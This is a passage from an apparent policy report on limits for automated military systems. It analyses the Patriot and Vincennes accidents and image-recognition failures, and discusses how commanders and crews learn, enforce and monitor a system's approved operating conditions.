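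On 2 April a Patriot radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Ding, nearby Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. A tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Patriot's newer interceptor uses its own seeker to find the target in the last part of its flight. With no missile there, it hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

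Central Command's investigators concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. Because all three groups were looking at tracks from the same kind of radar, they were not independent checks.

It is harder to say who could have known about the ghost track, which Ding treats as the least predictable part of the Patriot accidents. But the system's design determined what would happen when a crew brought a launcher to ready in automatic mode, and somebody could have written that on a card beside the console. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought that was unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

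The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, then withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This stopped further accidents but largely ended Patriot's role in the war, because the Air Force could seldom approve a shot at a ballistic missile in time. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

The Army later increased oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But in a 2006 test of new software, Hawley's team still saw frequent friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003. By 2017, training was still not much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient.

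### USS Vincennes, 1988

The US Navy cruiser Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines radar, computers, displays and weapons to defend ships against many fast targets at once. Engineers had written its rules, and it did not use machine learning, so a change in training data cannot explain what happened.

The Navy had tested Aegis in easier conditions than those in the Persian Gulf. Ding cites a government audit that found that testing at the contractor's land site had limited realism and that the tested and fielded versions differed. At sea, the crews could guess when a mock attack would come and roughly from where. Richard and colleagues argue that differences like these make test results weaker evidence about a system in use.

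Civilian air routes covered more than half of the Gulf's navigable water, and airliners made over 1,000 flights a week. On 3 July, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at close range when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew reported.

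| Subject | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to about 12,950 feet at launch | A rapid descent; the ship later reported 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A code in a mode that both civilian and military aircraft use | A code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
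| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, about 3 miles from its centre | A turn into an attack profile |
| Type of aircraft | None, because Aegis could not identify types | An F-14 |

The false F-14 signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had selected the airliner on the screen, but the equipment that read identification codes stayed pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and unusual atmospheric conditions let signals from there reach the ship.

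The altitude error is harder to explain. The captain's large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so the captain relied on spoken reports from people at smaller consoles. One operator may have read out the range as the altitude. Navy medical staff suggested that stress had led the crew to fit the data to an attack they expected, though Ding notes that later studies put more weight on overload and awkward displays.

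Some writers have blamed a change in the airliner's track number. They say the captain asked about the airliner by its old number and received data about an American aircraft that was landing. Ding considers this possible but not settled. The official investigators found no duplicate designation of the airliner's track during the critical period and ruled out a related mix-up on the data link between ships. The published evidence does not fully reconcile the two accounts.

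Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was flying straight at the ship and not answering warnings. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. A better display might have saved the airliner if Crist was right, but Crowe's view implies that the problem lay more in what the crew had been told to assume.

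Those instructions were poor. A directive required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The captain had noticed that airliners usually flew along the centre of their corridor, and he considered an aircraft 3 miles off centre suspicious. The crew took the airliner's silence as a sign of hostility, although its pilot was busy with the climb and probably not listening to the distress frequency. The rules suggested locking on with fire-control radar as a further warning, but airliners normally can't detect it.

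People outside the ship knew enough to expect confusion. On 8 June, another US warship had ordered a British Airways flight to turn, nearly causing it to collide with another airliner. The regional command first sent its ships airline schedules on 28 June. The schedules listed Flight 655, but the flight took off 27 minutes late on 3 July. Years earlier, Matt Jaffe, an engineer working on Aegis, had argued for an indicator to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

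Afterwards, Crist ordered a correction to the "unknown assumed enemy" directive. Crowe recommended improving the displays, including a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The investigators found no culpable conduct and judged the captain's decision reasonable given the information he had received. They also wrote that a captain who had relied only on Aegis's own data might not have fired. The Vincennes crew might therefore have done better to trust Aegis more, unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted their system too much.

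### Image recognition from a new angle, and in snow

Two results from trained models are now history, but they show how changed conditions affect this kind of software.

In 2021 Patrick Tucker reported in Defense One on an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson said that engineers had trained it on images of a single missile taken at an oblique angle. They then gave it images of several missiles, taken by another sensor from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but behaved as if it were 90% sure.

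The false assumption was that high confidence meant high accuracy. A commander's order to ignore detections below 80% confidence would have removed few of the mistakes. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that such models get worse "unpredictably and without warning" outside their training data. The confidence score did not reveal the problem in this case. But the engineers knew the angle of both sensors, so anyone who compared the two sets of images would have had good reason to run another test before relying on the score. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Because this was an experiment, the error only wasted time.

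In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. Maven's figure fell to 30% or less in snow. An assumption that a score from one season applies in the next would fail here. A fair comparison would also need the analysts' score in snow, because snow makes tanks harder for people to see too.

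Models have improved enormously since then, so neither figure is a guide to those of late 2026. Comparable public results for newer military models are hard to find, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar conditions remains. Armed forces that hold such results have a reason not to publish them, because an enemy would learn which weather or camouflage to use.

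Ukraine offers better evidence on how quickly an enemy can change conditions. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the rate was 6%. Excalibur does not use a trained model to recognise targets, but its decline shows that a success rate measured a month ago can be almost useless as a guide to current performance.

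The same jamming made some AI more useful. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, because they no longer needed a constant radio link to a pilot. This estimate doesn't measure how well the software distinguishes a tank from a lorry, or a fighter from a civilian.

### Which limits would have helped

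Limiting approval to a named theatre would not by itself have prevented any of these accidents. The United States had chosen to use Patriot in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, and it sent Vincennes to the Gulf because of the threat from Iranian shore-based missiles. A theatre limit would have helped only if it had made somebody study the local conditions and write them into the approval. The table shows what such an approval might have changed.

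| Case | Limit on conditions | Guidance, training or design | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Restart the computer every eight hours | A warning that gave a number | Very little |
| Tornado, 2003 | Criteria based on Iraq's missiles; no self-defence launches without a working link to battalion | Practice with false alarms | The aircraft's hidden identification fault |
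| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode off unless a missile attack is under way | A clear explanation of what "ready" does | The false missile track |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Probably none that would have kept the ship useful | Airline schedules, better displays and a second person to check altitude | Misreading under fire |
| Air Force test, 2021 | Only the camera angles used in training | A warning about confidence scores | Errors at angles that nobody had tested |
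| Maven in snow, 2024 | Extra checks while snow lies | The accuracy figure for snow | Tanks that people also miss |

Dhahran is the clearest case for a written limit, because specialists understood the cause and a crew could have followed the limit without using judgement. The case is weakest for Vincennes, where Aegis had the right altitude and identification code, so a narrower approval of the system would not have prevented the main errors.

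The Tornado case falls in between. Headquarters could have let the isolated battery keep firing at ballistic missiles but barred it from firing at supposed anti-radiation missiles until its communications equipment arrived. A real anti-radiation missile might then have killed the crew. With nearly 1,400 friendly flights a day, the ban looks like the better choice, but nobody knew before the war how few missiles Iraq would fire.

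In both the Tornado and Vincennes cases, the crew that fired did so under a self-defence exception to the normal rules, a weakness that a list of places would miss. Patriot had no general role against aircraft, and the rules in the Gulf normally required positive identification before a ship engaged. If an approving authority carefully limits normal use but lets crews do whatever they think necessary in self-defence, its limits don't cover the situation in which crews have least time to think. The authority can specify what evidence of an attack crews should look for in that theatre, though it cannot remove their right of self-defence.

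The ten days between the losses of the Tornado and the F/A-18 only partly support Kwik's argument that quick reporting can stop failures from recurring. Commanders reacted quickly, but the new standby procedure had a flaw that nobody had found in a test. A change made after an accident needs at least a short trial, even if it seems only to restrict how the system is used.

Identifying friendly aircraft was still a problem two decades later. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss and a near miss to many causes, some systemic.

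### The cases nobody investigates

All the fatal cases above come from inquiries into disasters. Nobody convenes a board when a crew correctly holds its fire, so these cases cannot show how often operating assumptions fail. The same two Patriot shootdowns can look terrible or rare, depending on what one divides by:

- **Per engagement:** 2 of 11 American Patriot engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, or 18%.
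- **Per flight:** 2 of about 41,000 coalition flights ended this way, or 1 in 20,500.

The first figure matters to a commander about to fire, and the second to a pilot about to take off. Neither includes the people Patriot protected. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas and almost certainly stopped them all, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

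It is also easy to lose track of near misses. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports that Patriot nearly engaged friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War because of the same classification problems. No aircraft was lost, and the Army came out of the war more confident in the automatic mode. A record of those incidents would have provided evidence of the problem years before the inquiries of 2003.

Investigating only disasters can also push the next crew towards the opposite mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the USS Stark in error and killed 37 sailors. American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The captain of the Vincennes fired fourteen months after the attack, and investigators listed the Stark among the reasons.

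Inquiry reports also cover causes selectively. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page report on Vincennes, and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Military officers usually staff boards of inquiry, and Ding argues that they prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. If that is right, the official record probably understates how many failures began with an assumption that designers made and operators had no chance to see.

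## How limits reach commanders and operators

Testers knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but nobody told the crews who fired in 2003. Operators must be told a system's limits in a form they can act on.

The desert airbase's approval permits automatic mode only if air traffic control has confirmed within the past hour that the airspace is closed to civilian aircraft. This limit exists because only 12 of the 300 test runs involved such aircraft. The table uses invented wording to show what might happen to the limit in the documents and devices that carry limits to a crew.

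| Carrier | What it can express | How the airspace limit might appear | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval memorandum | Limits and the evidence for them | The full condition, with the 12 runs | Little, but few people at the base read it |
| Rules of engagement | When and against whom crews may use force | "Crews may engage hostile drones in closed airspace" | The hourly check and the reason for it |
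| Weapon control order | How freely crews may fire at the moment | "Weapons tight" | Everything about civilian aircraft |
| Special instructions | Each day's airspace, routes and radio channels | "Airspace closed 06:00 to 10:00" | The link with automatic mode |
| Capabilities and limitations report | What testers found | "12 runs with civilian aircraft" | Any order to do something about it |
| Tactics manual | Recommended ways to use the equipment | "Check airspace before selecting automatic" | How recent the check must be |
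| Training certificate | Who has passed which course | "Qualified in automatic mode" | Whether the course covered reopened airspace |
| Interface | The system's current state | A green light marked "AIRSPACE" | When somebody last confirmed it |

At 09:50 the operator sees a green light that a colleague switched on at 08:40. The confirmation is 70 minutes old and the crew is violating the terms of the approval, even though nothing in the documents is false.

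Different staffs write these documents and revise them at different speeds. A weapon control order can change in seconds, special instructions usually change daily with the flying programme, and a manual may stay unchanged for years. The documents can therefore contradict one another, for instance when the day's instructions reopen the airspace at 09:30 but a printed card by the console still gives 10:00. Headquarters can prevent some of this confusion by ordering crews to follow the strictest version until a named officer resolves the conflict.

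### Rules of engagement

Armed forces usually have standing rules of engagement, which apply until somebody changes them, and add further rules for a theatre or a single operation. Under the American standing rules, which centre on self-defence, a unit commander has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act (an attack) or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack). Higher authority can also declare an enemy force hostile, and troops may then attack its members without waiting for either. Theatre rules can add or remove permissions, for example by requiring a senior officer to approve the use of certain weapons or attacks on certain targets.

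Troops often carry a short version of these limits on a card. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian experiment in which officer cadets saw such a "Red Card" while they decided whether to shoot at people on a screen. They had orders to open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

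The airbase's software recognises five types of drone but cannot identify hostile intent. If the crew uses automatic mode, somebody has in effect decided beforehand that any drone of those types in the closed airspace is hostile. The rules should state this, or the crew may believe the software has assessed intent.

Rules of engagement are a poor place for limits on wind speed or software versions, because the lawyers and operations staff who maintain the rules may not know when engineers change a sensor.

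### Weapon control orders

Air defence crews also receive a much shorter instruction, which a commander can raise or lower as the situation changes. American and NATO forces use three levels:

| Order | When the crew may fire | An unidentified drone 3 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | At any target not positively identified as friendly | The crew may fire |
| Weapons tight | Only at targets identified as hostile | The crew waits for identification |
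| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a specific order | The crew waits unless the drone attacks |

These orders are quick to send over a bad radio link, and every trained crew knows them. But they are addressed to people, so if headquarters orders "weapons hold" and the operator leaves the system in automatic mode, it will still launch at the next drone it detects. The base therefore needs a fixed setting for each order. "Hold" should mean automatic mode is off, and "tight" should allow it only if the rules of engagement already treat those drones as hostile.

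"Weapons free" is easy to misread. It relaxes one restriction on firing, but the law, the rules of engagement and the approval still apply. For example, the crew still may not shoot down a civilian airliner, even though it is not "friendly" in the military sense.

### Why "use with caution" fails

Suppose the limitations report contains the line "Use with caution near civilian aircraft." A commander reading it would know there is a risk, but not how near is too near, what to check or when to stop. One commander might add a lookout, another might switch the system off, and a third might carry on as before, and all three could claim to have followed the advice. The 1991 warning to Patriot users about "very long run times" had the same defect, because it didn't specify how long was too long.

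The phrase also protects the testers who wrote it, because after an accident they can point to their warning, even though it gave the commander nothing to do differently.

A useful warning tells people what to do under a condition they can observe, such as "If air traffic control has not confirmed closed airspace within the past hour, switch to manual mode." Testers can write such a warning even when they do not know where the danger begins, as with the desert approval's rule on more than four drones at once.

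*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British teaching case, includes a worst-case scenario in which a commander launches an urgent strike recommended by an AI system. The system's data on civilian movements are flawed, many civilians die and the strike fails. The case suggests that the commander might have reconsidered if the system had emphasised the limits of those data or required further validation before recommending the strike. The scenario is hypothetical, so it is not evidence of how commanders behave. Requiring a check, such as a new drone flight, gives the staff a task, whereas a note about poor data leaves the commander to guess how poor they are.

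### A commander's guide for the desert airbase

This invented guide turns the approval into instructions that fit on one page. It covers automatic mode only.

- Approved use: Stop the five drone types in the test report, within 4 km of the control tower and below 600 m, in daylight, from 1 August to 30 September. Run automatic mode for no more than four hours at a time, with no more than six launches in 24 hours.
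- Prohibited use: Any other base; any target other than those drones; any time friendly drones are flying; any software except version 2.3.
- What the tests support: There were no wrong launches in 300 runs, so the true rate is probably below 1 in 100 for the mixture of objects tested. Only 12 runs involved civilian aircraft. Do not rely on the system to recognise them.
- Check the surroundings before activation: Air traffic control has confirmed closed airspace within the past hour (write down the time). Today's patrol found nobody under the flight area. Visibility is above 5 km, wind is below 12 m/s and there is no dust-storm warning.
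- Check the system and crew before activation: The software fingerprint matches and the abort control works. One certified operator is watching, with no other duty.

| Sign that an assumption has failed | Required action | Whom to call |
|---|---|---|
| The airspace reopens, or the last confirmation is an hour old | Switch to manual mode | Air traffic control, extension 210 |
| Somebody enters the ground under the flight area | Switch to manual mode | Patrol commander, extension 215 |
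| A fifth drone appears, a laser hits a camera, or the crew sees an unfamiliar drone or decoy | Switch to manual mode and save the recording | Intelligence officer, extension 230 |
| Three alarms in an hour turn out to be birds | Switch to manual mode | Duty engineer, extension 222 |
| The abort control fails or the video freezes | Disable the launchers | Duty engineer, extension 222 |
| The system launches at anything except a drone | Switch to manual mode until headquarters restores automatic | Headquarters duty officer, extension 400 |

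In every case, the crew records the time and tells headquarters within the hour. The crew acts before telephoning an engineer, because the engineer may take ten minutes to answer.

The guide restores the hourly check that the green light left out. A better screen would show "Airspace confirmed closed, 12 minutes left", so nobody would have to remember when the last call was. The airport's guide would be shorter, because the crew there might use alarms only to decide where to look.

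### Advance control directives

Even with written guidance from headquarters, a commander can be responsible for a system that he or she has never seen working. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders first work with a system and then record the conditions under which they accept responsibility for its use.

The proposal is meant for systems that people cannot supervise well in real time. Some, such as missile defences, act too fast. Others, such as an uncrewed submarine crossing empty ocean for weeks, are so slow that the supervisor's attention drifts. A swarm involves too many machines at once. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the British defence laboratory Dstl add jammed communications as another obstacle. They conclude that control set in advance may sometimes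 be the only feasible kind.

Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they refuse in case they later become unable to decide. These documents carry more legal weight when the patient understood the options and discussed them repeatedly with doctors. Similarly, a commander would spend time with the system in simulations, exercises and trials, with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. Simulations would slow down fast engagements and speed up slow patrols so that a person could follow each decision.

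The commander would then sign a document. Devitt suggests that it cover nine things: a description of the system, its operating conditions, the authorised missions, legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, lines of responsibility, safety procedures, plans for recovering damaged machines, and records for later review.

At the desert airbase, the commander might watch 50 simulated attacks at quarter speed, including one in which the airspace reopens while an interceptor is in the air. The commander might then require a longer warning from air traffic control than the approval does. The directive would record this stricter condition and the reason for it.

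Under Devitt's conditions, a commander's signature does little to establish moral responsibility if the commander received only partial information, chosen to suit someone's agenda, or if superiors would punish a refusal to sign.

Devitt cites medical evidence for the objection that nobody can foresee the relevant situations. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but much research finds no link between them and the outcomes that matter, partly because choices near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition. Planning ahead should be even harder in war, because the enemy tries to create situations that nobody planned for.

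Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited, and that only patients can change their minds about the agreement. It may be possible to plan for a small set of functions and forbid the rest. The directive can require manual mode for anything outside a short list, so the airbase commander does not have to imagine every object that might cross the sky.

This answer works only if someone notices that the situation is outside the list and if stopping is safe. At the airbase, a crew is watching and can usually stop in time, but a drone that hunts tanks beyond radio range has no crew to notice that refugees have joined the column. The answer is therefore much stronger for a supervised defence than for some of the unsupervised systems that Devitt most wants to govern. The directive is still a proposal, and Devitt leaves its specific legal requirements and operational limits to each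 state.

### Do people heed stated limits?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the most direct recent test, which used a very simple limit. The study compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants decided whether aircraft on a screen were friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested under these conditions and others as "still undergoing testing".

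The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from an adviser described as tested, and 4.6% of the time when the adviser was described as still in testing. For the public the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, so the warning made almost no difference. The cadets noticed the warning, which is encouraging for anyone who writes limits for soldiers. The result doesn't show that the warning improved their decisions, because the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, and a "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right.

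According to a statistical model, cadets had about an 8% chance of following wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, compared with about 18% for the public. Both groups often rejected correct advice, in 44% and 45% of the trials analysed. Some participants may have trusted their own first answer. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but Kahn and colleagues cannot prove that this training caused the difference, and they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

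Israeli personnel also showed more distrust of targeting software than blind trust in it. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a military targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 people, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. One limitation is that no lives are at stake in an experiment. Greater willingness to accept the software's advice is also an improvement only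 when the advice is good.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

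The ten correct suggestions may partly explain the contrast with the soldiers. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A counter-drone system that has been right for a month is more like the radiologists' aid than the cadets' unfamiliar adviser. Crews who heed a warning on the first day could therefore give it less weight as the system performs well, just when the cranes begin to migrate.

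On-screen labels do not always influence people either. In the Australian experiment, 54 cadets watched clear video clips and another 27 watched darker, blurred ones. The clips had correct AI labels, wrong ones or none. The labels had no significant effect on decisions to shoot in either group. Samples this small could miss a modest effect, but the cadets seem to have relied on what they could see for themselves, which was not always safe. In one clear scenario with a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94% to 32% when a person in military clothing held an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle. Most cadets would have shot the person with the camera, and correct labels did not significantly improve decisions.

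Tired operators may also misjudge how far to trust themselves. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept 36 trained American service members awake for more than 24 hours while they searched sonar images for threats on the seabed. Software highlighted possible targets but missed some and raised false alarms. The participants' accuracy with the software stayed stable, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right, and their trust in the software fell. They never worked tired without the software, so the study cannot show that it kept their accuracy up. The study still gives a reason to avoid rules such as "launch only if you are confident", because confidence is less reliable when operators are tired.

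None of these experiments gave troops a specific operating limit, such as "not tested with more than four drones", and then checked whether they stopped when a fifth appeared. An armed force could run that trial fairly cheaply in a simulator. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise a system's anomalies, backed by standing procedures. It reports that the Israeli military already uses this approach.

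### Secrecy, turnover and other people's models

To keep a system's weaknesses secret from the enemy, headquarters may give the crew an instruction without the reason for it. Soldiers follow many such orders, but an operator who does not know why a rule exists cannot tell when it matters most and may ignore it when the base is busy. Headquarters could leave the reasons out of the printed guide and explain them to the commander and operators in person. It should at least note in the guide that a reason exists and who can explain it, so that a new crew does not assume the rule is outdated.

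Staff turnover can undo this work within months. If tours last six months, the commander who rehearsed with the system will soon be replaced. A successor who signs the old directive without repeating any of the rehearsal has not accepted responsibility in Devitt's sense. The base could stay in manual mode until the new commander has spent a day in the simulator. That would briefly weaken its defences, but probably less than a commander who does not know what the system was never tested against would.

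A model's limits are harder to convey to a commander when an ally supplies the model. The Cove imagines a decision at 02:47 in which an Australian commander has ninety seconds to consider a recommendation with a confidence of 0.94, and the commander's legal officer has thirty of those seconds. A partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent sixteen hours compiling the target's pattern of life. The confidence score does not show whether anyone has tested the model in that region or what it tends to mistake for a lawful target.

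The Cove proposes a spoken drill. The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identity and any warning about where the data came from, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising a strike. The drill would take perhaps ten seconds and would expose a missing item, but not limits that the partner has kept secret. Afterwards, the unit would record the model, the score and the evidence used to verify the target, so that patterns could be seen across many strikes.

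Allies could also attach a short label to each shared tool, such as "Tested in desert, summer, daylight. Not tested in cities." This would disclose far less than error rates or a list of decoys that fooled the tool. If a partner refuses to share even this label, the receiving commander can treat the output as a lead and require separate evidence before any strike. The Cove's article includes a reminder that commanders can say no.

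### Detailed limits and command by intent

Many Western armies teach commanders to explain the purpose of an operation and let subordinates choose how to achieve it. A page of numerical restrictions seems to contradict this. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where, on one account, a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. A crew working through a long checklist while drones approach could also lose sight of its purpose.

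Devitt proposes that orders to people leave room for interpretation, while instructions for autonomous systems spell out many more options, conditions and risks. Headquarters might tell the airbase commander to keep the runway open without endangering civilian aircraft. The commander could choose between shelters, jammers, guns and manual mode, but could not widen the conditions for automatic mode beyond what the approving authority allows.

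This division fails when the restricted tool is the only one that could work. If eight drones arrive together and the tests covered no more than four, the guide requires manual mode, but one operator cannot select eight targets in time. The commander must either obey and risk losing aircraft and people, or disobey and rely on untested behaviour, although the airspace is closed and most of the risk falls on the base itself. Headquarters has the test data and time to think, so it should decide this case in advance and put the answer in the guide.

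## Enforcing, monitoring and renewing an approval

Suppose headquarters has told the crew never to use automatic mode against more than four drones, and eight arrive. The crew can disobey unless the software enforces the limit. If the software counts the drones and switches to manual mode at the fifth, the crew has no choice. If the limit is only in the printed guide, the crew can break it, and an inspector may find out from the log a week later.

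A limit built into the machine works just as well when the crew is tired or frightened. But it also holds when breaking it would save lives. It can restrict only what the machine can measure. In its directive, the Department of Defense expects autonomous weapons to stay within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" as well as limits on time and area, but a drone can stop for snow, for example, only if it can detect it.

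### Limits in the machine

The table shows how engineers might build some of the desert airbase's limits into its equipment.

| Limit | Airbase example | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Interceptors turn back 4 km from the control tower | A correct position and map | The position drifts, or somebody enters the tower's coordinates wrongly |
| Time | Automatic mode ends after four hours | A clock that survives a restart | A restart sets the count back to zero |
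| Target class | The system launches only at the five drone types | The model's own classification | The model classifies a crane as a drone |
| Software setting | The crew cannot lower the evidence needed for a launch | Control over who configures the system | A repair restores the factory setting |
| Access | Only certified operators can select automatic mode | One up-to-date account per person | An account stays open after the operator's certificate lapses |
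| Automatic shutdown | The launchers switch off if the abort signal drops out | A sensor that detects the fault | The same fault disables the sensor, or a false warning removes the base's defence |

The target-class limit is weaker than it looks because it relies on the model's own classifications. It restricts launches to objects that the model classifies as one of the five types, and classification is the part of the system most likely to be wrong.

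A second check helps most if it uses a different source of data. If the model and a separate lock that reads the positions aircraft broadcast each miss 1 airliner in 100, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same airliner about once in 10,000 cases. If both rely on the same camera, that rate could be close to 1 in 100.

People have to enforce the rest. No sensor at the base can establish that the operator has no other duty, or that nobody is herding goats under the flight area. The machine can enforce some limits that people enforce now. A data link from air traffic control could end automatic mode an hour after the last confirmation that the airspace was closed, which would solve the problem of the green light that stayed on too long. But a broken cable would also end automatic mode, even with no aircraft within 100 km.

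Engineers also have to decide which limits the crew may override. A reasonable rule is to lock the limits that protect outsiders, such as the airspace limit, and let the commander override those that mainly protect the base or its equipment, such as the wind limit. Each override should need a named officer and leave a record that the crew cannot delete.

### The F-35's regional data

The F-35 fighter shows how an armed force can prepare software for a particular theatre. Its sensors pick up radar signals and compare them with stored data to identify the source, such as an enemy missile battery, a friendly ship or an airport. These data are part of the mission data load, which the aircraft needs in addition to its ordinary software. Because each region has its own mix of radars, the US Reprogramming Laboratory prepares different loads for different regions.

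An F-35 with the data load for the wrong region can still fly, but it may misidentify a threat or fail to recognise it. Its main software would have the same version number in both regions, so an approval for such an aircraft should name the data load as well as the version.

A load's label shows where engineers meant pilots to use it, but not how well it works there. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, once reported that the laboratory was using cumbersome software tools and outdated or incomplete hardware. DOT&E later found that the laboratory still lacked adequate equipment to test the loads fully under realistic stress. These findings are more than five years old. The office's F-35 report for fiscal 2025 does not discuss mission data, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the laboratory has fixed these problems.

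Regional data are easier to check than a trained model. An engineer can look up whether the data load contains a certain radar, but has to test a drone detector with cranes to find out whether it recognises them.

### Logs, inspections and near misses

A useful log records what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, which mode and version were running, who was on watch and what that person did. Kwik suggests that design standards could require military AI to record every input and output. Aegis recorded enough for investigators to establish that Iran Air Flight 655 was climbing, but even a complete log omits anything the sensors missed.

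Relying on people to report faults also leaves gaps. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the maintenance system cannot log these resets automatically and pilots have historically under-reported them, so the reliability figures do not accurately reflect how unstable the systems are. DOT&E recommends recording the resets automatically.

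Inspectors can check a unit's log against records kept outside the unit. If the base's log shows automatic mode on at 09:50, and air traffic control's records show that it last confirmed closed airspace at 08:40, the crew broke the hourly rule. Unannounced visits can also reveal whether the operator has other duties.

Near misses are more informative than accidents because they are more common. At the airbase they would include every interception that the operator called off because the target was a bird. The crew can also collect them without launching anything, by leaving the system in manual mode and recording each object at which automatic mode would have launched. These records would take little effort to collect. At the airport base, about 3,000 airliners a month would pass the sensors. If automatic mode would not have launched at any of them, a month of records would support an upper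 bound of about 0.1% on the chance of launching at an airliner, compared with 22% from the 12 test runs. The 135,000 clean runs needed to justify automatic mode there would take 45 months, and a software update could make much of that evidence obsolete, so the second commander should not expect automatic mode soon.

Crews will report few near misses if each report leads to a reprimand. Military aviation often runs two separate inquiries after an accident for this reason. In one, investigators look for causes and promise witnesses that commanders will not use their statements to punish them. In the other, investigators gather their own evidence for discipline. The airbase could treat honest mistakes reported within a day as safety matters and reserve punishment for deliberate breaches, repeated carelessness and altered logs. Any operator should be able to stop automatic mode if they suspect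 a problem, but only headquarters should be able to restore it after a wrong launch.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a growing mismatch between the conditions or behaviour that testers recorded and those in use. It can be hard to notice because the system may show no sign of a problem.

The easiest check is to compare field inputs with the test data. Engineers keep a summary of the size, speed and height of every object in the tests, and software compares each week's tracks with it. Suppose 3% of the objects in the tests had wings longer than 1.5 m, but the share in the field reaches 30% in early October. The engineers would then know that the test results no longer represent what flies over the base, even before they know whether the system has made a mistake.

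This comparison can flag harmless changes and miss important ones. A new camera lens may change every image without causing any errors. If the enemy starts using the same model of quadcopter as local surveyors, images of it will look the same even though it may now be hostile.

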